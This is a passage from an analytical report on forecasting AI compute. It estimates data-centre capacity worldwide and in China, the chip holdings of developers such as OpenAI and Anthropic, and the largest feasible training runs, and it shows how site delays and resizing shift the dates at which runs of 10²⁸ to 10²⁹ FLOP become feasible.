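Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's role in AI, assumes a much sharper slowdown. It starts with about 30 GW of AI data centres worldwide at the beginning of 2026. Annual growth then falls from around 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold in 2031, when the total reaches about 370 GW. These rates are for power, and growth measured in H100e would be somewhat higher because chips become more efficient.

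Europe 2031 checks its result against the supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips. It projects about 700 machines by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI chips, they could make enough chips for 390–430 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. The forecast needs about 340 GW of new capacity, which is less than these machines could supply, but it could still be too high if memory or packaging runs short.

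### Combining methods that disagree

The methods give different totals for 1 January 2028. Each row of the next table allows one quarter between sale and operation. The site-based figure assumes that all capacity grows at the same rate as the capacity on the June list, which rises 2.1-fold during 2027.

| Method | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| World total of 42 million at the start of 2027 × growth of listed sites | 87 |
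| Sales growing 2.2-fold a year, from the spending trend | 102 |
| Sales growing 2.5-fold a year | 108 |
| Total growing 3.3-fold a year since the end of 2025 | 162 |

The forecaster can discard the last row because newer data have replaced its growth rate. The other three are within 25% of one another. Some of the remaining difference arises because the June list leaves out buildings that companies started after June and will finish by the end of 2027, but the list also assumes that every listed building will be finished on time. The equally weighted geometric mean of the site plans and the 2.5-fold trend is 97 million H100e.

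A year later, the June list would give 93 million H100e and the trend 272 million. Averaging them would make no sense, because the lower figure only reflects where the list ends. A reasonable scheme would give site plans most of the weight for the first year, about half by the end of the second, and almost none by the end of the third. These weights are a judgement, and a forecaster should change them as evidence emerges of how accurate each method has been.

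Supply limits should cap the forecast, not be averaged with the site total. If site plans add up to 110 million H100e but manufacturers can deliver only 95 million by the relevant date, the forecast should be at most 95 million. The simulation should also cap deliveries of each type of chip, because a shortage of Rubin chips would delay Rubin buildings even if there were plenty of older chips.

Switching from the site-based total to the trend can also create a false jump. If the site-based total is 90 million H100e at the end of 2027 and the trend gives 108 million for the same date, the switch would add 18 million overnight. The forecaster should keep the combined forecast at its existing level when switching and take only the growth rate from the trend.

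Europe 2031 bases its world total on a trend, but its European total on a database of existing and announced sites of at least 10 MW. The European total rises from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW by 2031. Europe 2031 assumes that companies will build most announced projects, and argues that projects not yet public will partly make up for those that are never built. They may, but how far they do so depends on the date. For 2027, unbuilt projects are the bigger problem, because there is little time left for new ones to open. By 2031, many of the sites in operation could be ones that nobody had announced in 2026.

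### Chinese sites

China needs its own correction because the list includes far fewer of its sites. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's chart are Chinese. In early November 2026, Horinger, Wuhu, Zhangbei and Envision Galaxy Ulanqab together had about 214,000 H100e. Dividing by 46% would give 465,000 H100e for the whole country, but Chip Briefing reports that Chinese companies already had about 1.16 million at the end of 2025. These four sites hold less than a fifth of that amount, though the list also includes other Chinese sites, such as VNET's in Ulanqab.

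China's share of the world total is also uncertain. The 1.16 million H100e are about 6% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and Europe 2031 gives a similar 5%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs data that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. This estimate counts chips by country rather than by owner, which may explain part of the difference. The share is about 11% when measured in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more power for the same arithmetic, so forecasters of training compute should use the share in H100e.

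Epoch AI has few permits to rely on for Horinger, so it dates the buildings from other evidence. It inferred that three of them were running, partly because satellite images showed coloured blurs on the cooling fans, which suggested that the fans were turning. For Building 2, a local government notice mentioned a "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI treated this as the end of structural work and added three months for installing servers, which gives 22 December. One report mentions a second phase of up to 50 buildings, but this is unconfirmed and Epoch AI's projection excludes it.

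The chips are harder to determine than the dates. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates for both Huawei sites.

| Site | Projected IT power before (MW) | After (MW) | Projected H100e before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 346 | 351 | 168,000 | 141,000 |
| Wuhu | 457 | 453 | 222,000 | 151,000 |

The combined power barely changed, but the computing capacity fell by a quarter. At Wuhu, Epoch AI had assumed that the current chips were all Huawei Ascend 910Cs, about 101,000 of them. The revised estimate has 23,000 of these, plus two other Ascend models and 84,000 Nvidia H20s. For Chinese sites, a forecaster should therefore use a wider range for H100e than for power. The revisions lowered the projections by less than 0.1 million H100e, which hardly affects the world total.

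Chinese building plans are also a weak guide to future compute, because chips are scarce and buildings without them add no compute. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

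TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for a planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies about 0.49 H100e per chip, so 160,000 chips would amount to about 78,000 H100e, almost as much as Horinger has now. A forecaster should first estimate how many chips Huawei can make and then divide them among DeepSeek, Horinger, Wuhu and other buyers. DeepSeek plans to use its chips for inference, so they would add to China's total but not to the compute available for training.

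## How much of the total can go into one training run?

A single training run uses only a few per cent of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11% of the 16 million H100e in operation. Its spending suggests that its largest run uses roughly a fifth of its chips, which would be about 350,000 H100e, or 2% of the world total. The 11% figure is uncertain, and the estimate of a fifth is much more so.

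### How many chips OpenAI and Anthropic had

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into chips in five steps:

1. Start with 1,900 MW and allow for an error of up to 50 MW either way, because OpenAI rounded the figure.
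2. Allow for the chance that OpenAI meant facility power. This gets a probability of 10%, and in that case the model divides the figure by a PUE of 1.1–1.7.
3. Multiply by a factor of 0.9–1.2, in case the disclosed figure is itself slightly wrong. The median is now 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.
4. Divide the power among chip generations. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips for several years at a time, so the chips it added each year should match the mix that Nvidia had sold shortly before. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500 W chip and a 1,000 W chip, for example, the first would get 60% of the added power.
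5. Divide each generation's power by the IT power per chip, and convert the chips into H100e. The median is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

This works out to about 890 H100e per MW, which is between the figures for Nvidia's Hopper and GB200 chips, as expected for a mixture of the two.

The second step could change the answer most. If the 1.9 GW were facility power, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e. An estimate based on spending makes that less likely. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at market prices would pay for about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000. Neither total includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them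 might raise the total by up to 25%, but OpenAI probably couldn't use them for training.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI widens this to 1.0–1.9 GW. Epoch assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per MW, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, at 977. The average of 865 H100e per MW gives the median of 1.19 million H100e. Spending suggests a larger gap between the companies, since Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while its power was nearly three quarters as large. Anthropic may have paid less per chip, or added much of its capacity late in the year.

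For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the hard part is estimating how much of the parent company's compute the lab can use. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's running chips between 32% and 67%, and the Meta lab's share of Meta's between 33% and 80%. Both ranges are largely guesswork, so a forecaster should keep them wide.

### Growth in 2026

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of the year. Epoch AI takes this to mean roughly four times as many H100e as a year earlier, which would be 7 million H100e for OpenAI.

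About 6 million is easier to justify. If OpenAI kept its 1.74 million H100e and filled the added power with GB200 chips, at 1,210 H100e per MW, it would have 5.4 million H100e at 5 GW and 6.6 million at 6 GW. At $1.30–2.00 per H100e-hour, roughly the prices of 2024 and 2025, $50 billion pays for an average of 2.9–4.4 million H100e over the year. Growth from 1.74 to 6 million at a constant percentage rate would average 3.4 million, which is within that range.

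Anthropic reported in its stock-market prospectus that it spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At the same range of prices, that pays for an average of 1.3–2.0 million H100e during the quarter. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). If the two figures cover the same costs, spending rose by about two thirds between the first quarter and the second.

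Anthropic's commitments for later years are much harder to convert into chips. Forlini reports $417 billion for compute that starts in 2026 or 2027, under contracts lasting between one and 20 years. That is $83 billion a year if spread evenly over five years, but $21 billion a year over 20. Anthropic has also begun to lease data centres directly from companies that build and manage them, so some of its future capacity may be at sites with no connection to Amazon or Google.

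SpaceXAI's share of the compute at its own sites is shrinking as the sites grow. Google agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 280,000 H100e. If all of those chips are at Colossus 2, at most 1.2 million of that site's 1.475 million H100e remain for SpaceXAI, and Anthropic's share, which is unknown, reduces that further.

The leading developers' shares of the world total can't keep rising indefinitely. If OpenAI has 6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the world total follows the sales trend to 42 million, OpenAI's share will have grown from 11% to 14% in a year. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the world total, so their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Well before then, their growth would depend on how fast manufacturers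 can make chips, so a forecast for 2028 or later needs a cap on each developer's share.

### Serving users, experiments and final runs

A developer uses its chips to serve users, run experiments and carry out the final training runs that produce its released models. The most detailed public breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI produced it by combining press reports of OpenAI's total spending with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

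| Use of compute | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Experiments and other research | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training runs | about $0.5 billion | 7% |

The research figure is partly an assumption. OpenAI reported $1 billion of research compute as one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed this meant two years. The documents also dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

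Two Chinese developers show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used figures from MiniMax's and Z.ai's Hong Kong share listings. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the size of its models and compared it with the company's research and development (R&D) spending on compute. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, which accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost. Both companies spend a few per cent of what OpenAI does, so the similarity only modestly supports using 10% for other frontier developers.

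Developers use so much compute for experiments because a failed final run would waste months of work on many chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who explained that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before committing to such a run.

OpenAI split its compute evenly between serving users and R&D in 2025, which left around 900,000 H100e for R&D at the end of the year. Anthropic's R&D share was probably higher. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is 60% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill, if both reports define compute the same way.

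More R&D compute does not always lead to a larger final run. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found that it could improve its models faster through post-training, the training that follows the first long pass over text and other data. A forecast of the largest feasible run may therefore be correct even if no developer carries out a run that large.

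### What share of its chips a developer uses at once

An annual share of spending understates how many chips a run needs, because the run lasts only part of the year. If final runs take 10% of R&D compute and R&D takes half of the total, final runs use 5% of the year's chip time. If all of this went into one run of 100 days, the run would occupy:

5% × 365 ÷ 100 = 18% of the developer's chips

Denain and Wu warn that their shares measure spending, which differs from arithmetic performed because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. This doesn't affect the calculation here, which uses the share of chip time. Spending measures that fairly well if all the chips cost about the same per hour.

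Two past runs used a larger share. GPT-4.5 trained on an estimated 40,000–100,000 H100s from about May to September 2024. Interpolating between the year-end estimates gives OpenAI about 200,000 H100e at that time, so the run used 20–50% of them. The spending data imply that OpenAI had more, which would make the share smaller. Grok 4's run used about 100,000 H100e, a little under half of SpaceXAI's total, which was somewhat more than the 203,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2024. A smaller developer probably has to devote a larger share of its compute to one run to compete.

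A reasonable central estimate is that a large developer can put 20% of its compute into one training run, with a range of 10–40%. It could go higher by pausing its experiments, but beyond about half it would also have to take chips away from its paying users.

The chips in a training run also have to work together. Anthropic has software that assigns different jobs to its Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips, but combining several types in one run is harder than giving each type its own job. For a developer with several types of chip, the largest group of similar chips may be a better starting point than the total.

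### The training compute formula

Once the forecaster has a number of chips, the size of the run follows from four factors:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration in seconds

For example, 100,000 H100e running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilisation perform:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is almost the same as the estimate for Grok 4. Doubling any factor doubles the result, so forecasters can scale it to other cases.

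**Utilisation.** Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports utilisation between 17% and 55% for past runs, with about 34% for GPT-4, and assumes 30% for future ones. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Generating the attempts is inference, which leaves more of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, so the true figure is poorly known. A run that spends half of its chip time on pretraining at 30% and half on reinforcement learning at 10% averages 20%, so it is a third smaller than the example above.

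**Number format.** The H100e unit is based on an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers (FP8). An H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers (BF16), so a BF16 run achieves half as much compute as an FP8 run with the same H100e and utilisation. MiniMax-M2 was the only model in Denain and Wu's sample whose developer said it had trained in FP8. A developer's reported utilisation may also be measured against the 16-bit peak. A run that achieves 40% of a chip's 16-bit peak achieves 20% of its 8-bit peak, so the utilisation in a formula that uses H100e should be 20%.

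Several well-known training runs, including those for Llama 3 and Grok 3, lasted about 100 days. Training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI expects this growth to stop because runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. The trend would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so a forecaster who extends past growth in training compute beyond 2027 has to assume that developers will add chips faster to compensate.

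The next table applies the formula to OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Except for the number of chips, the ranges are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Factor | Middle | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Share used for the run | 20% | 10–40% |
| Utilisation of 8-bit peak | 30% | 20–45% |
| Duration | 100 days | 60–165 days |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.7–4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

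The range for the result assumes that the four errors are independent, and so combine to a factor of about 2.7 either way. Multiplying all the low values, or all the high ones, would give a factor of more than six, but the four inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. A run in BF16 would halve all three values in the last row. The share of chips contributes the most uncertainty, so better information about how OpenAI divides its compute would narrow the range more than another measurement of its data centres.

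### When several sites can train one model

So far the calculation has treated a developer's chips as one pool, although they are spread over many sites. To examine whether this is realistic, Epoch AI designed a training run that would use 10 GW of facility power across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre-optic network would connect them. With GB200 servers, the sites would hold about 9 million H100e, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or 100 times the size of Grok 4's training run.

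The design uses data parallelism. Every site has a complete copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. It then calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's numbers. The sites combine their gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy before starting on the next batch. Exchanging the gradients takes time, so the question is how long that takes compared with the calculation:

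1. The model has 72 trillion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data).
2. Each batch has 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million adjustments. To finish in 100 days, it has to make one every 4.8 seconds.
3. For each adjustment, neighbouring sites exchange about 1.1 petabits of data (1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits). At 6 petabits per second, this takes about 190 milliseconds.
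4. Light needs another 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre.

The exchange therefore takes a little over 0.2 seconds, less than 5% of the time between adjustments. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take less than five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

The weakest assumption is the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller experiments, and the largest batch for DeepSeek v3, a well-documented Chinese model, had 63 million. If batches were limited to 110 million tokens, the run would need an adjustment every 0.48 seconds, and the exchange would lengthen training by up to 45%. More fibre would shorten the exchange, but never below the 24 milliseconds that light needs to cover the distance.

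Developers have split training runs across buildings or data centres only on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, probably close to one another, and Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. The network also has to be in place before the run starts, as SpaceX's trouble with slow links at Colossus 1 shows.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because sites can generate attempts at tasks separately, without exchanging gradients every few seconds. The same is true of generating synthetic training data. Epoch AI expects both to take up much of the compute in very large runs, and analysed pure pretraining as the hardest case to distribute. For a run that is mostly reinforcement learning, a forecaster can count more of the developer's sites but should also assume lower utilisation.

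Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because a long-distance network adds engineering work, permits in several states and more ways for a run to fail. It expects them to use one site for clusters of up to about 1 GW and several sites for clusters of more than 10 GW. Most of the largest runs of the next few years are likely to use clusters between those sizes, for which the choice is uncertain.

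### How much weight to give one campus

A delay at a developer's largest campus matters a great deal if a training run has to fit on one campus, because that campus then limits the size of the run. If the developer can combine sites, the delay only reduces the total. Stargate Abilene has been able to hold a run of 350,000 H100e since its second pair of buildings opened in May 2026. But if OpenAI has 6 million H100e at the end of 2026, a run using a fifth of them would need 1.2 million, slightly more than Abilene's whole capacity.

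Suppose a campus the size of Abilene is late, and OpenAI's next-largest campus has 500,000 H100e (an illustrative figure). The table shows how many chips one training run could use, in millions of H100e.

| Assumption | Campus on time | Campus late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run must fit on one campus | 1.02 | 0.50 | −51% |
| Run can combine sites | 1.20 | 1.00 | −17% |
| Equal chance of either | 1.11 | 0.75 | −32% |

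The delay has three times as much effect if the run must fit on one campus. In each draw of a simulation, the forecaster can sample whether the developer can combine sites, then use the developer's total compute if it can and its largest campus if it can't. The probability of combining sites should be higher for later years and for companies that are building the necessary network. Microsoft, for example, plans to connect its large AI sites in different regions so that one training run can use several of them.

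Even on a single campus, a company may not use all the chips for one run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

### The largest runs so far

Few developers publish their training compute, so most figures for the largest runs are estimated either from the number of chips and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and the number of training tokens. The usual rule for the second method is six operations per active parameter per training token. Active parameters are those the model uses to process any one token.

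| Run | Evidence | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion active parameters, about 30 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | 0.9–4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | Largest run known in September 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest runs of 2026 | Inferred from available chips | 1.2–1.8 × 10²⁷ |

The GPT-4.5 range assumes BF16 and 30% utilisation, and would be twice as high in FP8. The last row is less certain than the others because it does not describe a particular disclosed run. Its upper figure is the middle estimate for OpenAI above. Its lower figure assumes 200,000 H100s in FP8 for three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

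Both figures are below the trend. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and one year of that growth from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is within the range for OpenAI, which could reach it by using 28% of its end-2025 capacity instead of 20%. The trend and the chip counts are compatible for 2026, but neither is evidence that a developer has carried out a run of that size.

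## How do delays and resizing move the date at which a very large run becomes feasible?

If every data centre opens three months late, a run of any given size becomes feasible three months later. A permanent shortfall in capacity also delays the run, and the length of the delay depends on how fast capacity is growing. These two rules work when a developer can use many sites. When a run has to fit on one campus, its date depends on a handful of buildings, and a long delay at one of them may not affect the run or may push it back by most of a year.

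### Two rules for smooth growth

Let C(t) be the planned capacity at time t and N the number of chips a run needs. The feasibility date is the first t at which C(t) reaches N.

If every site that has not yet opened slips by d months, capacity on any later date equals the capacity planned for d months before that date. It therefore reaches N exactly d months late.

Now suppose the sites open on time but only ever hold a fraction f of their planned capacity. If capacity doubles every T months, it has to grow by a further factor of 1/f to make up the shortfall, which takes:

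Delay = T × log₂(1/f)

For a 30% shortfall, f is 0.7 and log₂(1/f) is 0.515. With a doubling time of seven months, the delay is 3.6 months. The same shortfall causes a longer delay when growth is slower.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Delay from a 30% shortfall | Delay from a 50% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 7 months | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| World total, at 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 4.7 months | 9 months |
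| Power of the largest site | 10 months | 5.1 months | 10 months |
| Chips that a fixed budget buys, at 1.4-fold a year | 25 months | 12.7 months | 25 months |

The formula also gives the shift in date caused by other forecasting errors. If a run achieves half the expected utilisation, it needs twice as many chips and becomes feasible one doubling time later.

Usually only some of the sites are late. If a share s of new capacity slips by d months and the rest opens on time, the two rules combine into:

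Delay = T × log₂[1 ÷ (1 − s + s × 2^(−d/T))]

If 40% of capacity is six months late and total capacity doubles every seven months, the run becomes feasible 2.0 months later than planned. This is slightly less than the 2.4 months a simple average would give, because the late sites are a share of a growing total. The formula holds for any run that was originally more than d months away.

### How many chips each run needs

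At 35% utilisation for 120 days, one H100e performs 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing the size of a run by this figure gives the number of chips it needs. The last column uses 30% utilisation and 100 days, the less generous values that gave the middle estimate for OpenAI.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Million H100e at 35% for 120 days | Million H100e at 30% for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁸ | 1.39 | 1.95 |
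| 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.79 | 3.90 |
| 1 × 10²⁹ | 13.9 | 19.5 |

The smallest of these runs is 20 times the size of Grok 4's. Switching between the two columns changes the number of chips by a factor of 1.4, which is equivalent to 3.4 months at a seven-month doubling time. The examples below use 35% and 120 days. They give the date a run could start, and the trained model would come at least four months later.

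### Records for a single site

In August 2024 the largest known AI data centre was Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e. By March 2026 it was Amazon's New Carlisle, with about 690,000. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the record sizes up to May 2026 and found that they grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. When it varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The last record in the fit was 760,000 H100e at Meta Prometheus, which Epoch AI has since corrected to 419,000. New Carlisle therefore still held the record that month, and the final point falls by about a tenth, which is too little to change the trend much.

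Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (90% interval: eight to 13 months), rising from 237 MW at Papillion to 946 MW at Colossus 2. Computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which implies that each megawatt at the largest site supports about 1.4 times as much capacity as a year earlier.

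The trend of record data centre capacity doubling every seven months does not continue smoothly into 2027. In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast a gap after Colossus 2 that would end when Google's Goodnight campus in Texas opened in October 2027. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to bring the record back to the trend by early 2028. The outlook for both sites has since worsened. Cedar Rapids should have only 2.25 million H100e by mid-November 2027, about half the 4.6 million that the trend gives, so the record would be about one doubling, or seven months, behind. Hyperion has been delayed by at least a year.

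The power forecasts had shown the same weakness in September. The three record sites Epoch AI then expected in 2028 had about half the power the trend predicted, and a line fitted to the planned records alone rose only 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five planned sites. Any list of sites also levels off in its later years.

### Capacity at one site arrives in steps

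Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026), updated on 25 July, projects that the site will have 124,000 H100e in December 2026, 249,000 in February 2027 and 2,011,000 in October 2027. Nearly nine tenths of the capacity therefore arrives in a single step. The site would be too small for a run of 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in September 2027 but would have more than enough capacity in October.

If a run has to fit on one site, its feasibility date is the earliest date on which any site has enough chips. Two consequences follow, and neither agrees with the smooth rules:

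- If the first suitable site slips, the feasibility date moves by the length of the slip or by the gap to the next suitable site, whichever is smaller.
- If the first suitable site shrinks, the date does not move at all unless the site falls below the number of chips needed. It then moves by the whole gap to the next suitable site.

The forecasts for a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which needs 2.79 million H100e, changed twice in 2026.

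| Forecast as of | First site large enough | Capacity (million H100e) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 | 15 November 2027 |
| 30 October 2026 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 (June estimate) | 1 January 2028 |
| 27 November 2026 | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.5 (July estimate) | 13 May 2028 |

The first change came when Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids on 30 October. The site would still have been large enough after a cut of up to 24%, but this one was 39%. Under the smooth rule, a shortfall of that size would mean a five-month delay. The actual delay was just under seven weeks, because Hyperion was the next site expected to be large enough.

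The second change came from the power supply at Meta's Hyperion site. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) describes nine buildings, three of which were complete on 19 September with most of their cooling installed. But the site depends on gas turbines that the local utility, Entergy Louisiana, expects to have running by the end of 2028. On 27 November Epoch AI moved its date for the first stage, with 2.84 million H100e, to 31 December 2028 and its date for the full 5.24 million to the end of 2029. The twelve-month delay at Hyperion delayed the date at which the run becomes feasible by only four and a half months, because Fairwater Wisconsin took Hyperion's place.

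Hyperion's first stage is now only 2% larger than the run requires. A further 3% cut would leave it too small until the end of 2029, and such estimates are usually off by far more than 3%.

### The same calculation with current figures

The next table compares the trend in single-site records with the first known site large enough for each run, assuming that the run can use the whole site.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Trend | June 2026 projections | Latest figures, early December 2026 |
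|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁸ | November 2026 | October 2027, Goodnight | November 2026, Colossus 2 |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | June 2027 | November 2027, Cedar Rapids | May 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin |
| 1 × 10²⁹ | October 2028 | None | None by the end of 2029 |

The date at which the smallest run becomes feasible moved almost a year earlier, and the date for the next size up moved six months later. On 30 November Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, 6% more than a run of 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs. If the true capacity is within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate 80% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that the site has enough. That chance should rise in early 2027, since Epoch AI projected in August that the site would reach 1.82 million H100e by 25 February.

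But SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, so probably none of them can use 94% of it for one run. Goodnight may then be the first site to give a single user enough chips, in October 2027, eleven months later. Epoch AI lists Google as Goodnight's owner and Google DeepMind as its user, but marks both as speculative.

Goodnight's date is also uncertain. A regulatory filing listed 12 September 2026 as the completion date for its first building, but Epoch AI expected the building to open in mid-December, based on the state of the cooling equipment in April. If the whole campus slipped another three months, the date for a run of 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP would move by only six weeks, because Microsoft's Abilene expansion should reach 1.48 million H100e on 11 November 2027.

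For the run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the May 2028 date is weaker than its precision suggests. In *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI expected the Wisconsin campus to reach 3.3 GW by late 2027 with four very large buildings. Microsoft has since changed the design to eleven buildings, and the forecast relies on the two-year build time that Epoch AI assumed for the last nine, counted from May 2026. If they take 33 months, like the first building, they will open in February 2029. Three other sites should be large enough before then:

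- Stargate Shackelford should have 3.62 million H100e by November 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026).
- Hyperion's first stage should open on 31 December 2028.
- Project Jupiter should have 5.10 million on the same day, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026). This date is a stormwater permit's end date plus one year for caution.

A nine-month delay at Fairwater would therefore push back the date at which a very large run becomes feasible by about six months. Microsoft and OpenAI will probably share the campus, so one of them would also need 62% of the campus's chips to do the run.

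No listed site comes close to the 13.9 million H100e needed for a run of 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The nearest candidate is a larger version of Hyperion. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* announces an expansion to 5 GW of IT capacity. At about 2,540 H100e per MW, the density Epoch AI assumes for the present plan, the expanded site would hold 12.7 million H100e. This is 9% too few, but chips newer than those in the present plan would probably make up the difference.

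### Joining two sites

A developer that can train across two campuses can reach these sizes earlier, and its dates depend less on any one building. OpenAI uses all 1.02 million H100e at Stargate Abilene and probably shares the 769,000 at Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft. A run of 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need all of Abilene and about half of Atlanta, so OpenAI may have had enough chips since 1 November 2026. But Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and Microsoft owns those at Atlanta, and there is no public sign of a fast link between the two sites.

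Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses would be easier to combine for one training run, because Microsoft owns the chips at both and plans to connect its large AI sites. Epoch AI expects the second Wisconsin building to open on 20 February 2027, which would bring the two campuses to a total of 1.66 million H100e.

The October cut to Cedar Rapids delays the earliest feasible date for a 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP run by six months if the run must fit on one site, but causes no delay if Meta can join the best pair of sites, Cedar Rapids and Prometheus. If Meta is the user of Cedar Rapids, as Epoch AI guesses, it will have 2.25 million H100e there on 15 November 2027. The run needs another 534,000, and Prometheus already had 770,000 at the end of November 2026.

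If Cedar Rapids belongs to someone else, the next pair is Stargate UAE and Abilene, both for OpenAI. In the June 2026 data, they together reach about 3 million H100e on 1 January 2028, but they are on different continents.

Even a run of 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP becomes theoretically possible if a developer can connect more sites for training. Project Jupiter, Fairwater Wisconsin, Shackelford and Abilene should have a combined 14.3 million H100e at the end of 2028. OpenAI would have to use 98% of the chips at all four sites, including Microsoft's share of Fairwater, so this run size is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

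### Putting probabilities on the dates

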